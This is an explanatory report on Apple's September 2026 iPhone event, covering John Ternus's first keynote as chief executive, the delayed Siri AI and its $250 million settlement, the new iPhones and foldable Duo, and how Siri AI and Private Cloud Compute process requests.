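# Apple's September 2026 iPhone event: John Ternus's first keynote as CEO and the launch of Siri AI

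## Why did so much depend on Siri and a new chief executive?

Apple held its September 2026 iPhone event on September 9, eight days after John Ternus succeeded Tim Cook as chief executive. It was Ternus's first keynote in the job. Apple presented the iPhone 18 Pro models and a foldable phone, the iPhone Duo, and set September 14 for the release of iOS 27, the next version of the iPhone's operating system. iOS 27 included Siri AI, a rebuilt version of the voice assistant that Apple has shipped on iPhones since 2011.

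More depended on Siri than on the new iPhones, which arrive every September, because Apple had promised much of the new assistant in June 2024 and had not delivered it. Since then, it had advertised the new Siri, postponed it, replaced the people in charge of it and agreed to pay $250 million to settle with customers who had bought phones while the ads were running. Ternus, a hardware engineer, inherited the job of showing that Siri now worked.

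### From commands to a language model

The older Siri worked roughly like a very large menu operated by voice. Software turned speech into text, matched the text to one of the types of request Apple's engineers had prepared for (set a timer, call someone, play a song), picked out the details and ran the matching function. "Text Mom that I'm running late" fit this scheme well because the task was to send a message and the only details needed were a recipient and some words. A request that matched nothing on the menu, or that needed several functions in a row, usually ended in a list of web results or an error.

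A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, works differently. It learns from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to handle a request in almost any wording, carry on a conversation and compose answers that no engineer wrote in advance. Given a list of things that apps can do, it can break a request into steps and pick a function for each. Apple calls the entries on that list app intents. Apple and outside developers define the specific actions their apps can take, according to Axios' *Meet "Apple Intelligence," the iPhone maker's flavor of AI* (2024). But a language model may answer the same request differently on two occasions, and its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones, whereas users could generally tell when the old menu failed.

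An *on-device model* runs on the phone's chip, so requests need not leave the phone, but the model has to be small enough to fit there. A *cloud model* runs on servers in a data center. It can be far larger and handle harder requests, but each request has to leave the phone, along with any private information in it. When Apple (2024) introduced Private Cloud Compute, its own server system for cloud models, it promised that the system would never retain or expose users' data and that independent experts could inspect the code.

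*Personal context* means the information the assistant can search to answer a request, such as a user's messages, emails, photos and calendar. *Onscreen awareness* is the ability to read what is on the screen and act on it. In Apple's example, a friend texts a new address and the user says "Add this address to his contact card", without naming the friend or reading the address out.

Another of Apple's 2024 examples was the question "When is Mom's flight landing?" John Gruber examined what answering it requires in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025), published on his technology blog, Daring Fireball. The old Siri could already identify "Mom", since users had long been able to call or text relatives by nickname, but the other steps were new. The assistant has to search the user's email or messages for a flight, pick the trip Mom is taking now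 rather than one from 2019, and look up that flight's live status. It also has to be right every time. Gruber wrote that a user who arrives at the airport for 4:30 will be annoyed if the plane lands at 7:30, and in real trouble if it landed at 1:30.

### The promise and the delay

Apple showed the flight example on June 10, 2024, at its annual developers' conference, as part of Apple Intelligence, its name for the AI models and features built into its operating systems. The announcement was unclear about dates. Apple wrote in the main text that Siri "will be able to" take hundreds of new actions across apps, but wrote in a picture caption just below that Siri "can now" take them. Apple Intelligence would reach users in beta that fall, in US English, with some features following over the next year, so a careful reader could have worked out that the personal Siri might not arrive with that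 fall's phones.

Apple promoted the smarter Siri in ads and videos when the iPhone 16 went on sale in September 2024, and ran the ads for several months before pulling them, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026).

On March 7, 2025, an Apple spokeswoman told Gruber in a statement that over the previous six months Siri had become able to take typed requests, answer questions about Apple's products, and pass requests to ChatGPT. But the more personal Siri was "going to take us longer than we thought", and Apple expected to release it "in the coming year". Gruber took this to mean the operating system cycle beginning in fall 2025, which turned out to be a full cycle too early.

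Gruber also thought Apple was right to wait. An assistant with access to a person's private mail needed to be reliable, and he thought Apple could survive bad publicity more easily than a loss of its users' trust. This seems correct as an engineering judgment, but waiting did not help people who had bought a phone after watching the ads, and those buyers were about to sue.

Apple's head of AI, John Giannandrea, also lost control of Siri because of the delay. Later that March, *Apple makes changes to Siri leadership* (Nusca, 2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to get products built. Cook gave Siri to Mike Rockwell, who had led the Vision Pro headset and would report to the software chief, Craig Federighi, according to the Bloomberg excerpt in Daring Fireball's *Gurman* (2025).

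On December 1, 2025, Apple (2025) announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and would retire the following spring. Fortune (2025) wrote that he had become the face of Apple's AI struggles. Amar Subramanya took over Apple's AI models and machine learning research. He had spent 16 years at Google, where he ran engineering for the Gemini assistant, and then worked briefly at Microsoft. Subramanya reports to Federighi, the head of software, whereas Giannandrea had reported to Cook. So by the end of 2025, one executive was responsible for both Siri and the models underneath it.

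In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that Rockwell might stop leading Siri AI during 2027 or leave Apple, and that his duties would probably go to Subramanya and another of Federighi's deputies, Sebastien Marineau. This account of the report comes from Rechsteiner (2026), in *Bericht*. Apple has not announced any such change.

In the December 2025 announcement, Cook promised the more personalized Siri for "next year". The schedule seems to have slipped again within months. *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) links to a February 2026 post about a further delay to the features, which by then used Google's Gemini models. Apple (2026) unveiled Siri AI on June 8, 2026, nearly two years after the original promise.

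Much of what Apple promised for Siri in 2026 repeated what it had promised in 2024. Siri would still find things people had recommended, though the example was now a restaurant a friend had mentioned in a message instead of a podcast recommended by Jamie. Apple also promised onscreen awareness again, this time using a text about a potluck dinner and a recipe to save in the Notes app as examples. The new features were answers drawn from the web, a separate Siri app that keeps past conversations, and tools for drafting and editing text almost anywhere the user types. The release would be a beta, in English first, and would not initially be available on iPhones in the EU or anywhere in China.

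Apple's announcement did not include the question about Mom's flight from the original demonstration. Its new examples of personal context asked the assistant to find something the user already had, such as a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Separate examples covered live information, such as a musician's tour dates. The flight question requires the assistant to combine personal context with live information, so the original demonstration was a harder test than the examples Apple chose two years later, although a press release is weak evidence of what a product can do.

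On September 14, Siri AI reached the public, 27 months after the first announcement. Apple had abandoned AirPower, a charging mat that Gruber counts among the company's best-known delays, 18 months after announcing it.

### The $250 million settlement

Peter Landsheft sued Apple in federal court in Northern California on March 19, 2025, twelve days after the company confirmed the delay. Seven similar cases were later combined with his. The plaintiffs argued that Apple had advertised features that were not ready and that buyers had therefore overpaid for their phones. After three mediation sessions with a retired judge, the two sides signed the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) on May 5, 2026, five weeks before Apple unveiled Siri AI.

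In the settlement agreement, Apple denies all wrongdoing and points out that it had delivered more than 20 other Apple Intelligence features and expected to add the Siri features at no extra cost. No court has found against Apple, and the judge gave the deal preliminary approval in July without ruling on the merits. *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) repeats Apple's explanation to Reuters that it wanted "to resolve claims related to the availability of two additional features".

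The terms for claimants are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). A claimant must live in the United States and must have bought one of these phones there between June 10, 2024, and March 29, 2025:

- iPhone 15 Pro or 15 Pro Max
- iPhone 16, 16e, 16 Plus, 16 Pro or 16 Pro Max

The court's order requires that the phone was bought "for purposes other than resale". Lake describes this condition as not having resold the phone, which is stricter. As worded, the order does not exclude someone who bought a phone to use and later sold it.

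The presumptive payment is $25 per phone, but it can rise to $95 or fall below $25 depending on how many people claim. Lawyers' fees and administration costs come out of the $250 million first. The newsletter TidBITS, whose figures Lake reports, estimated that roughly 37 million phones are eligible and calculated that each payment would be $95 with about 1.8 million claims, or $25 with about 7 million. Both results imply that some $170 million to $175 million would be left to share. If every eligible owner claimed, the payment would be less than $5 per phone.

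Lawyers for the class expect far fewer claims than that. They told the court in November that claimants would probably receive at least $61.06 per phone, which is how much their experts think buyers overpaid. That overpayment would total about $2.3 billion across 37 million phones, so Apple is paying roughly a ninth of what the plaintiffs' experts think it gained from the ads.

Five of the plaintiffs opposed the deal because it treats all buyers alike, though they believed some had much stronger claims than others. The judge disagreed, reasoning that the missing Siri features were worth the same on every eligible phone. Claims are due by December 21, 2026. The court moved the final approval hearing up from September 29, 2027, to February 24, 2027, and nobody will be paid before the hearing.

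The case over the delayed features is separate from an older one, in which Apple agreed to pay $95 million over allegations that Siri had turned on without being asked and intruded on users' privacy. *Does Apple owe you cash?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) covers the older case. The two are easy to confuse because $95 is also the most a claimant can receive for one phone in the newer case.

### The succession

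Apple announced on April 20, 2026, that Cook would hand over to Ternus as chief executive on September 1 and become executive chairman. The board's vote was unanimous, according to *John Ternus is new CEO of Apple, Tim Cook is executive chairman* (2026). Apple had last changed chief executives in 2011, when Cook replaced Steve Jobs. Cook keeps some duties, including dealing with policymakers around the world, which is useful because regulation was an obstacle to bringing Siri AI to iPhone owners in both the EU and China.

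Ternus joined Apple in 2001 and has spent his time there developing products, including the Apple Watch, AirPods and Vision Pro. He was 50 when Apple named him chief executive and had run hardware engineering since 2021, according to Bloomberg's *Apple’s CEO to Hand Reins to Deputy After Record-Setting Run* (2026).

Ternus took over a company worth $4.6 trillion, so a $250 million settlement was tiny by comparison. Apple's weak spot was AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* described a rough start in AI and a company trying to catch up with its rivals. The same article predicted that the job would push Ternus outside his comfort zone in hardware. Siri AI, for example, was built by Federighi's software group. Apple had unveiled it while Cook was still chief executive, but it would reach the public two weeks into Ternus's tenure.

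## What did Apple announce on September 9, and what did Ternus say?

Apple named the event "Surprise and Shine." Ternus spoke briefly on stage at the Steve Jobs Theater, on Apple's campus in Cupertino, California. The audience then watched a recorded presentation, which Apple also streamed online.

Ternus took the stage to loud cheers, according to Ortutay's Associated Press report, *New Apple CEO unveils latest iPhone lineup* (2026). "We obsess over the details," he told the room, adding that Apple wanted its products to be very powerful but also simple. Herrera reported in Fortune that Cook and other executives were watching (*Apple unveils $2,000 iPhone Duo, its first foldable smartphone*, 2026).

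The recording opened with a short film in which people argue about how a movie should begin. In the last version, the camera follows a mysterious figure who turns out to be Cook. He waves the camera away, saying, "Not me. That's your guy." Then Ternus walked on.

### The hub speech

Ternus thanked Apple's staff and turned to AI within a minute. He argued that AI becomes more useful when it can work with a person's own life and apps, and that this makes the product at the center of that life more important. He called that product an "intelligent personal hub".

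Apple (2026) used the phrase in its press release for the new Pro phones without attributing it to anyone, but the line was Ternus's. In Rev's transcript of the recording, *Apple Event September 9th, 2026* (2026), he brings up the hub just before the four-minute mark as something "I like to think of". He uses the full phrase four times, the last in his closing remarks, and no other presenter uses it. Fox Business' *Inside John Ternus' first Apple launch event as CEO* (2026) also credits him with it.

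Ternus asked viewers to imagine designing such a hub from scratch. It would always be with its owner, be easy to use, and work with the owner's other devices. It would need a processor that could run models on the device, a network connection to reach larger models in the cloud, a big display, cameras, microphones, and a battery that lasts all day. He concluded that the result would be "remarkably familiar", because no product was better designed for the job than the iPhone.

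Lance Ulanoff, who interviewed Ternus for TechRadar's *'I love this place; it's in my blood. Goosebumps'* (2026), thought the description in the speech briefly sounded like a new AI wearable. Ternus told him that people want displays because they take in information much better by eye than by ear, and that he did not expect the phone to lose significance "in any way, shape, or form".

That is a reply to companies that hope to replace the phone with a new AI device. OpenAI, for example, is working on hardware with Jony Ive, Apple's former star designer. Jason Snell, who writes the Apple site Six Colors, called the speech a direct shot at such competitors. In *John Ternus enters, with folding phones and AI watches*, he granted that the head of a phone company would naturally say this, but thought Ternus was right.

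The rest of the speech was about privacy. An iPhone holds information about its owner's calendar, relationships and routines, and Ternus said that unnamed "others" collect such data, move it to their servers and "ask you to trust them". He said Apple Intelligence runs on the device whenever it can and uses Private Cloud Compute when it needs more power. Private Cloud Compute also runs on servers, so Apple is asking users for some trust too, based on the privacy promises it made in 2024.

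Snell and the technology writer M.G. Siegler both noticed that the hub idea recalled Steve Jobs, who more than 25 years ago described the Mac as a "digital hub" for people's other gadgets. Siegler (2026), in *The Apple Event Smelled of a Rich Mahogany*, thought the new name "could be catchier".

### The Siri AI demonstrations

After a first look at the Pro phones, Ternus handed over to Lilian Rincon, who presented Apple Intelligence and Siri AI. She began with Siri's usage, shown on the slide as "2.5 billion requests per day", according to *Apple's September 2026 Event, Verified on Apple's Pages* (2026), a minute-by-minute log of the stream. This figure covers use of Siri before the new version came out. It presumably counts setting a timer the same as searching a mailbox, and it does not show how many requests succeeded.

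In the main demonstration, a user asked Siri what Mom had mentioned wanting to make together during her visit. Siri found an email from Mom with recipes for Grandma's peach and lemon meringue pies, and a message in which she wrote that she wanted to make one of them when she came. It combined the email and the message in one spoken answer.

Then, at a market stall, the user asked Siri to add "the rest of the ingredients" to a grocery list. Rincon used this to show that Siri can see what the user sees and take action in other companies' apps, in this case one called Stuff. Siri has to identify which recipe the user means, extract the ingredients, and, because the user said "the rest," presumably leave out the ones already in front of the camera.

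This was closer to the 2024 demonstration than Apple's June examples were, because it required several steps across mail, messages, the camera and an outside app. Like the 2024 demonstration, it involved Mom, but it left out her flight, and neither request depended on live information. It was an edited recording, so it cannot show how often Siri gets this kind of request wrong.

Rincon went through the other examples quickly:

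- Siri in the Camera app adding several events to a calendar at once
- Siri drafting an email to a child's soccer coach
- a choice of new voices, with adjustable pace and expressiveness
- a Safari feature, Notify Me, that watches a web page and sends an alert when it changes
- the Phone app displaying a flight confirmation code when the user calls a business

The last two are part of Apple Intelligence more broadly, not Siri AI. Rincon also said Siri already works with more than 300,000 apps. Later, in the AirPods segment, a user out walking asked whether Carmen had mentioned a restaurant nearby. Siri named a fried chicken place Carmen had recommended, and the user asked for walking directions.

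Rincon ended by saying that Siri AI would be available as a beta in English, with five more languages in October and usage limits on features that need powerful servers. She did not read out the small print at the bottom of the slide, which said that Siri AI "will not be available in the EU and China". Apple's press release for the Pro phones has a similar footnote, but it names only the EU and adds the word "initially".

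### The chip, the cameras, the watch and the Duo

Sribalan Santhanam presented the chip next, saying that Apple Intelligence and Siri AI "demand even more compute" and that the A20 Pro would meet that demand. Apple then covered cooling, battery life and a game before spending about seven minutes on the camera, whose aperture can now open and close to control how much light gets in.

Apple Reference Image is a camera feature designed in response to AI-made images. The phone's sensor cryptographically signs the picture data at the moment of capture, and Private Cloud Compute turns it into a reference photo that nobody can alter. Anyone who doubts an edited version can compare it with the reference photo. Snell was not sure whether other companies had something similar, but he liked the idea that people could show a photo came from a camera.

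After the AirPods, Apple presented the Apple Watch and two AI features for it. Live Rewind lets the wearer double-press the crown to read what somebody said in the previous 15 seconds. Siri Recap listens to conversations throughout the day and writes a title, a summary and key points for each. Apple said that the features don't store audio or identify speakers, and that users decide when Siri Recap may listen. Both need Siri AI, and Apple promised them in beta, in English, later in the year.

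People near the watch have less say in its use than the wearer does. Siegler was comfortable with the features but not sure that the people around him would be. Snell doubted that "listening, but not recording" would reassure a public that already believes its phones are eavesdropping. In MacSparky's *A Few Thoughts Following Apple’s September 2026 iPhone Event* (2026), David Sparks, whose hearing is not so good, saw a practical use for Live Rewind because asking someone to repeat themselves gets awkward by the third time. But he also wanted to know how it works around other people before deciding how often to use it.

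Ternus then returned, said "one more thing", the phrase Jobs used to introduce surprises, and unveiled the iPhone Duo. It is about the size of a passport when closed and opens to a 7.6-inch screen. Ternus tied it to his opening theme by arguing that a hub so central to its owner's life would benefit from a larger display. The Duo's main AI feature was Smart Take, which automatically takes a group photo once everyone is ready.

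### How much of the event was about AI?

Apple presented AI first but spent more time on the Duo. In Rev's transcript, the AI part of Ternus's opening speech lasts 3 minutes and 17 seconds and Rincon's segment lasts 5 minutes and 11 seconds, together about 11 percent of a 77-minute recording. (The full stream runs 79 minutes in the log, which barely changes the percentage.) Siri AI got a little over three minutes of Rincon's segment. The Duo got about 23 minutes, or 30 percent of the recording.

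Counting the Watch's listening features raises AI's share to 15 percent, and adding the chip segment raises it to 19 percent. One of Sparks's notes on the event reads, in full, "Also, they said AI." Mentions of AI were also scattered through the parts on health, AirPods and photography, which may be why Snell felt that Apple had spent "a lot of time" on Apple Intelligence.

Apple's press release for the Pro phones gave AI less prominence. Siri AI appears in the subtitle and the first paragraph, but its own section comes seventh, after the camera, Reference Image, the cutout at the top of the screen, the chip, the cooling system and the battery. In the recording, Ternus had listed the phones' most important improvements as "intelligence, performance, battery, and camera". In the press release, the marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, listed the same four but put camera first and intelligence last.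 Apple seems to have expected people reading about a new phone to care most about the camera.

News outlets focused most on the foldable. Herrera's Fortune report first mentions Siri AI in a single sentence giving the release date of iOS 27. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Apple CEO unveils latest iPhone lineup*, a later version of the Associated Press story, spends two short paragraphs on Apple's AI. The headline of T3's *Apple iPhone Duo launch LIVE* (2026) mentions the foldable and the Pro's camera but not AI. Gonzales (2026), in *Apple Event 2026*, featured both, with the Duo in the headline and AI in the opening sentence.

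Readers seem to have had similar priorities. By 11:40 that morning, about 20 minutes after the stream ended, the Duo's discussion thread on the technology forum Hacker News was ahead of the threads on the Pro phones, the AirPods and the Watch combined, according to the log. This was partly inevitable, because Apple had already shown most of Siri AI in June, as Siegler pointed out, but had never shown a folding iPhone.

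Michigan Public's *Fold the phone* (2026), an NPR story, devoted more space to AI than most coverage did. Forrester analyst Dipanjan Chatterjee said Apple was betting on making Siri an "invisible intelligence layer" across its products. Apple had spent years promising a smarter Siri, he said, and "now the bill has come due". The story wrongly dates the release of iOS 27 to October.

### Prices and the missing iPhone 18

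| Product | US starting price | Pre-orders | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 18 Pro | $1,199 | September 12 | September 18 |
| iPhone 18 Pro Max | $1,299 | September 12 | September 18 |
| iPhone Duo | $1,999 | October 16 | October 23 |
| AirPods 5 | $129, or $149 with wireless charging case | September 9 | September 18 |
| Apple Watch Series 12 | $399 | September 9 | September 18 |
| Apple Watch Ultra 4 | $799 | September 9 | September 18 |
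| iOS 27 | Free | None | September 14 |

Apple did not announce a standard iPhone 18. It usually releases the standard and Pro models together, but analysts at Bank of America expect the iPhone 18 in spring 2027, Herrera reported. When Ulanoff asked about it, Joswiak said this was "the day to celebrate these new products". The iPhone 17 generation started at $799, so the cheapest phone in the new generation costs $400 more, at least until spring. The analysts thought the staggered release could raise Apple's average selling price, but that buyers on a budget might wait.

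The Pro models cost $100 more than their predecessors, an increase of about 9 percent for the smaller one. Apple did not explain the increase during the presentation, but it advertised a new leasing program with payments from $34.99 a month. Siegler remarked that this figure looks much nicer than $1,199.

A worldwide shortage of memory chips probably explains the iPhone price increase. Companies building computing capacity for AI want enormous quantities of memory, and phone makers have to compete with them for supplies. Apple had already raised prices by 15 to 33 percent across its Mac, iPad and home-device lines. In July Cook compared the situation to a "100-year-flood", and Apple issued a disappointing revenue forecast because of supply problems. The iPhone increase was small compared with the increases on those other lines, and Snell was relieved that it was not $150 or $200.

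Philip Michaels, a freelance technology writer, said in the NPR story that prices are rising while wages are flat. He added that the main attraction of the new phones seems to be software that people can also get on phones they already own.

Herrera reported that Apple's shares were down roughly 1.5 percent earlier in the day, recovered after Apple announced the Duo, and were up less than 1 percent in after-hours trading. The shares can move this much on a day without announcements, so these changes don't show what investors thought of Siri AI or Ternus.

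### Verdicts on the debut

Most commentators liked Ternus as a presenter. Siegler (2026), in *Apple Unveils the CEO Handoff*, called the keynote a success and found Ternus far more natural than Cook, whose presentations had always seemed a bit forced and over-rehearsed. The AirPods 5 segment impressed Siegler most, though many would call it the least interesting part. Ternus sounded excited about a modest upgrade that brought over features from more expensive models, and Siegler considers that kind of real enthusiasm the secret of Jobs's keynotes.

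Leander Kahney, the publisher of Cult of Mac, told Fox Business that Ternus put "a human face" on a big corporation and, like Jobs, thanked the teams behind the products. Sparks thought Ternus looked comfortable. Michael Gartenberg, an analyst who once worked in Apple's marketing department, called the event "a good start for the new CEO" after years of repetitive ones. The investor Gene Munster felt Apple had regained some of its "product mojo", though he owns Apple shares and was talking mainly about the Duo.

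Others thought Ternus made less of an impression. Ben Wood, chief analyst at CCS Insight, told the Associated Press that the new chief executive's arrival "felt like less of a story" than expected amid the excitement over the Duo. On the day of the event, the news site AppleInsider's *See the crowd go wild for John Ternus* (2026) described a crowd-pleasing echo of the Jobs era, but four days later its *Sunday Reboot* (2026) called Ternus's appearance a "muted introduction" in an event whose structure had not changed.

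Both descriptions are fair. Ternus had the best line of the day and the most anticipated product, but he speaks for only about 11 of the recording's 77 minutes, mostly to introduce other people. Siegler and Sparks would like Apple to go back to live keynotes. Siegler thinks Ternus would be good at them, and Sparks thinks highly paid executives "should have to sweat once in a while".

Cook's first keynote as chief executive, on October 4, 2011, six weeks after he took over, also featured a new Siri. Apple introduced the original Siri with the iPhone 4S and, as with Siri AI, released it as a beta. Cook left the demonstration to a colleague, Scott Forstall, as Ternus left his to Rincon, but Forstall gave it live on stage.

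Siri was a bigger part of Apple's sales pitch in 2011 than Siri AI was in 2026. The 2011 phone looked almost identical to the previous one, Siri was its most distinctive feature, and people had to buy that phone to get it. In 2026 Apple had a folding phone to show, and many existing iPhone owners could get Siri AI with a free update the following Monday. The handovers also differed. Jobs died the day after Cook's first keynote, while Cook was in the audience for Ternus's and had just joked on screen about leaving.

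## How does Siri AI handle a request?

The System Orchestrator, software on the phone, coordinates each request to Siri AI. It collects the information the request needs, picks an AI model to work on it, and has the right app carry out any action. Some of the models run on the phone and others on servers, so the orchestrator also controls what leaves the phone. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, called it "key to the privacy architecture of our entire system" at a press briefing on June 8, 2026, according to the transcript in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*.

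Apple described the parts of this system in June 2026, three months before the release. It did not publish how they handle any particular request, so explaining the keynote's grocery-list example requires some inference.

### Finding information and acting in apps

The orchestrator finds personal information using the Spotlight Semantic Index. Spotlight is Apple's search feature for the contents of a device. An ordinary search index lists the items that contain a given word. A semantic index also matches by meaning, so a search for "dessert" can find an email about Grandma's lemon meringue that never uses the word. Usually, a model converts each item into a long list of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar numbers, and the search finds the items whose numbers are closest to those for the question. Apple's June posts do not describe its method, but the name suggests this one.

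Apple says the index works entirely on the device. It covers Apple's apps, such as Messages and Photos, and other companies' apps if their developers connect them to Spotlight. The index doesn't include, for example, a restaurant tip in a chat app that isn't connected.

Siri AI can also use what is on the screen. Federighi said that models on the phone interpret the screen, including any text, and work out whether anything there is relevant to the request. The programmer Simon Willison inferred in June that these are vision models, which read an image of the screen. If he is right, developers don't have to write special code for Siri to read each app's contents. Willison added that such models were much less mature in June 2024, which may be partly why Apple could not deliver onscreen awareness when it first promised it.

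Siri AI acts through the App Toolbox, which gives it access to app intents, the actions that developers have defined. Each action has a name and slots for the details it needs. A shopping app, for example, might offer "add item", with one slot for the item and another for the list. The model picks the action and fills in the slots, and the phone runs the app's own code. Siri does not have to find and tap buttons, but developers must have provided the right action. Like the index, the App Toolbox works on the device.

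Siri AI sends questions about current events to what Apple calls its World Knowledge Service. Federighi said the company had built the service over many years and that Google Search was not its foundation.

### The five models

The models that interpret requests belong to the third generation of Apple Foundation Models, or AFM. Apple lists five of them in a research post but gives sizes only for the two that run on devices. It measures size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

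| Model | Where it runs | Size | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion parameters | General language tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On newer devices | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time | Expressive voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Not published | Most server work |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple chips | Not published | Making and editing images |
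| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Servers with NVIDIA chips | Not published | Complex reasoning, multi-step tasks using tools |

AFM 3 Core uses all of its parameters all the time, which is practical because it is small. Its predecessor was about the same size, and *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports that Apple compressed it to 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, 3 billion parameters take up less than 1 gigabyte. With the same compression, the 20 billion parameters of Core Advanced would take up about 5 gigabytes of working memory, which a phone also needs for other things.

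The phone keeps all of Core Advanced in flash storage, along with photos and apps, and copies only part of it into working memory. The model's parameters form groups called experts. For each request, a small part of the model processes the prompt and selects a set of experts, which the phone loads alongside the shared ones that stay in memory. The model makes a new selection from time to time during a long answer. Many large models select experts for every word or piece of a word they produce, but flash storage is too slow for that. How quickly Core Advanced selects and loads experts depends partly on the phone's chip.

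In June, the only iPhones Apple listed for Core Advanced were the iPhone Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max. Apple says the larger model improves voices and dictation, but doesn't claim that it makes Siri better at carrying out requests. Siri on an iPhone 15 Pro may therefore sound plainer but carry out requests just as well.

Apple trained all five models from a common starting point, using public, licensed, purchased and synthetic data, among other sources. It then fine-tuned them on examples of good answers and applied reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards a model's better answers. Finally, it compressed them using a method that simulates rounded-off numbers during training, so that the models lose less accuracy. Apple says it does not train the models on users' private data or their interactions with Siri.

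Apple's own graders compared the new models with the previous generation. On text, they preferred AFM 3 Cloud for 64.7 percent of prompts and the 2025 server model for 8.7 percent. They preferred AFM 3 Core for 45.6 percent and its predecessor for 23.3 percent. The preference was weaker on questions about images, where graders chose AFM 3 Cloud 37.8 percent of the time, its predecessor 9.6 percent, and neither more than half the time. Overall satisfaction with Cloud Pro was roughly 10 percent higher than with AFM 3 Cloud on text and 14 percent higher on images.

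These results make it very likely that the models improved. They are weak evidence of how good Siri AI is, because Apple tested versions still in development, used its own staff as judges and did not include any competitor's model. The tests also did not measure whether an assistant finds the right email or picks the right action.

### Adding the rest of the ingredients

In the keynote demonstration, Siri found an email from the user's mom with two pie recipes. Then, at a market stall, the user asked it to add "the rest of the ingredients" to a grocery list in Stuff. The table shows the most likely path for that request.

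| Step | Where | Documented or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
| A speech model turns the request into text | Phone | Documented |
| A vision model identifies the food in front of the camera | Phone, perhaps also a server | Apple documents visual understanding on the phone; a server's role is inferred |
| Siri uses the earlier conversation to work out which recipe the user means | Phone or server | Inferred |
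| The Spotlight index supplies the email with the recipe | Phone | The index is documented; a new search at this point is inferred |
| The orchestrator chooses a model | Phone | The choice is documented; its result here is not |
| The phone sends the request, the recipe and the image to a server | Phone to server | Inferred |
| The model leaves out what the user already has and returns the other items, with an action to run | Server | Inferred |
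| The App Toolbox runs the action in Stuff | Phone | Documented as the general method |

The request probably goes to a server, because it combines a conversation, a recipe, a camera image and an action in an app. Apple describes Cloud Pro as the model for this sort of work, but AFM 3 Cloud also understands text and images. Amar Subramanya, Apple's head of AI, said at the June briefing that the goal was to give each request to the model with "the best response at the lowest latency", meaning the shortest wait. Apple therefore has good reason to use a smaller model if one can compare a recipe with a box of peaches, and a model on the phone might be able to.

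If a server does the comparing, it needs the recipe and either the picture or a description of it, but not the user's mailbox, since the phone has already searched that. Apple does not explain in its posts how much else the phone sends along with the relevant part. If Mom's email also includes news about her health, for example, the phone could send the whole email or just the ingredients.

The server probably replies with a short instruction, such as "add flour, butter and sugar to the Groceries list." The phone then has to carry it out, because the App Toolbox is on the phone and the server can't access Stuff directly.

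Apple's June posts also don't specify whether the user must approve the items first. Developers can require confirmation for an action, but confirming every grocery item would get tiresome, and groceries are easier to delete from a list than a message is to take back. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a June demonstration in which Siri found a cookie recipe in the user's messages, put it in a party invitation and "prepared to send it to a group chat". That wording suggests that the user approves the invitation before Siri sends it.

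If a request goes to Cloud Pro, which runs in Google's data centers, the user has to approve sending the data. In July Apple added a pop-up that asks for permission before its AI features send data to Google Cloud, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026).

### How Private Cloud Compute works

With an ordinary cloud service, a user relies on the provider's promise to behave. The provider's servers decrypt the request, may keep a copy in their logs, and usually let some employees log in to fix problems. Apple built Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to make that kind of access technically difficult, even for Apple. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements:

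- **Stateless computation:** a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterward.
- **Enforceable guarantees:** the technology itself imposes the limits, so they do not depend on a company policy.
- **No privileged runtime access:** Apple's staff have no special way into a running server, even during an outage.
- **Non-targetability:** an attacker cannot go after one person's data without attacking the system broadly.
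- **Verifiable transparency:** outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

The phone enforces much of this itself. Before it sends anything, it requires proof of what software each server is running. The proof is a cryptographic fingerprint of the software, signed with a key that the server's hardware protects. Apple lists the fingerprints of its approved software in a public log, which it can add to but cannot edit without detection. If the server's fingerprint is not in the log, the phone does not send the request.

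If the fingerprint matches, the phone encrypts the request with the keys of the servers it has checked, so the machines that pass the request along cannot read it. In the 2024 design, the request also travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. According to a copy of Apple's 2024 explanation on a ComputerBase forum, the phone's rejection of unpublished software is one of the system's enforceable guarantees.

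Apple also left out the tools that administrators normally use to log in to a server and inspect it. According to Apple's original description, quoted in Gruber (2024), there is no remote shell (a way to type commands into the machine from elsewhere) or interactive debugger, because either would give attackers too many ways in.

This is considerably better than a privacy policy, because to collect requests secretly, Apple would have to publish the altered software, where a researcher might spot the change, or find a way to defeat the phone's check. But the software can still have bugs. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found a flaw that let an attacker write files with the highest level of access and redirect some of the system's operating data, according to Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*.

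### Apple's software in Google's buildings

Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple chips in Apple's data centers. AFM 3 Cloud and the image model still use Apple chips. Only Cloud Pro runs on NVIDIA chips, as The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second go* also reported. Those chips are in Google's data centers. Sullivan describes Cloud Pro as custom-built for Apple hardware, but Apple wrote in its research post that it optimized the model for NVIDIA chips.

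Google therefore owns the machines that handle Siri AI's hardest requests, and the owner of a machine can normally read whatever is in its memory. To prevent this, Apple first uses confidential computing, hardware features that encrypt and isolate the memory a program is using so that the rest of the machine cannot read it. Intel's version protects the main processor, and the version on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips protects the part of the machine that runs the model. NVIDIA confirms that Apple is using the Blackwell version. Two Google engineers, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google's own Titan chip checks the machine's hardware and start-up software. They also write that the software Apple and Google developed for the host machines is open source, so outsiders can inspect it.

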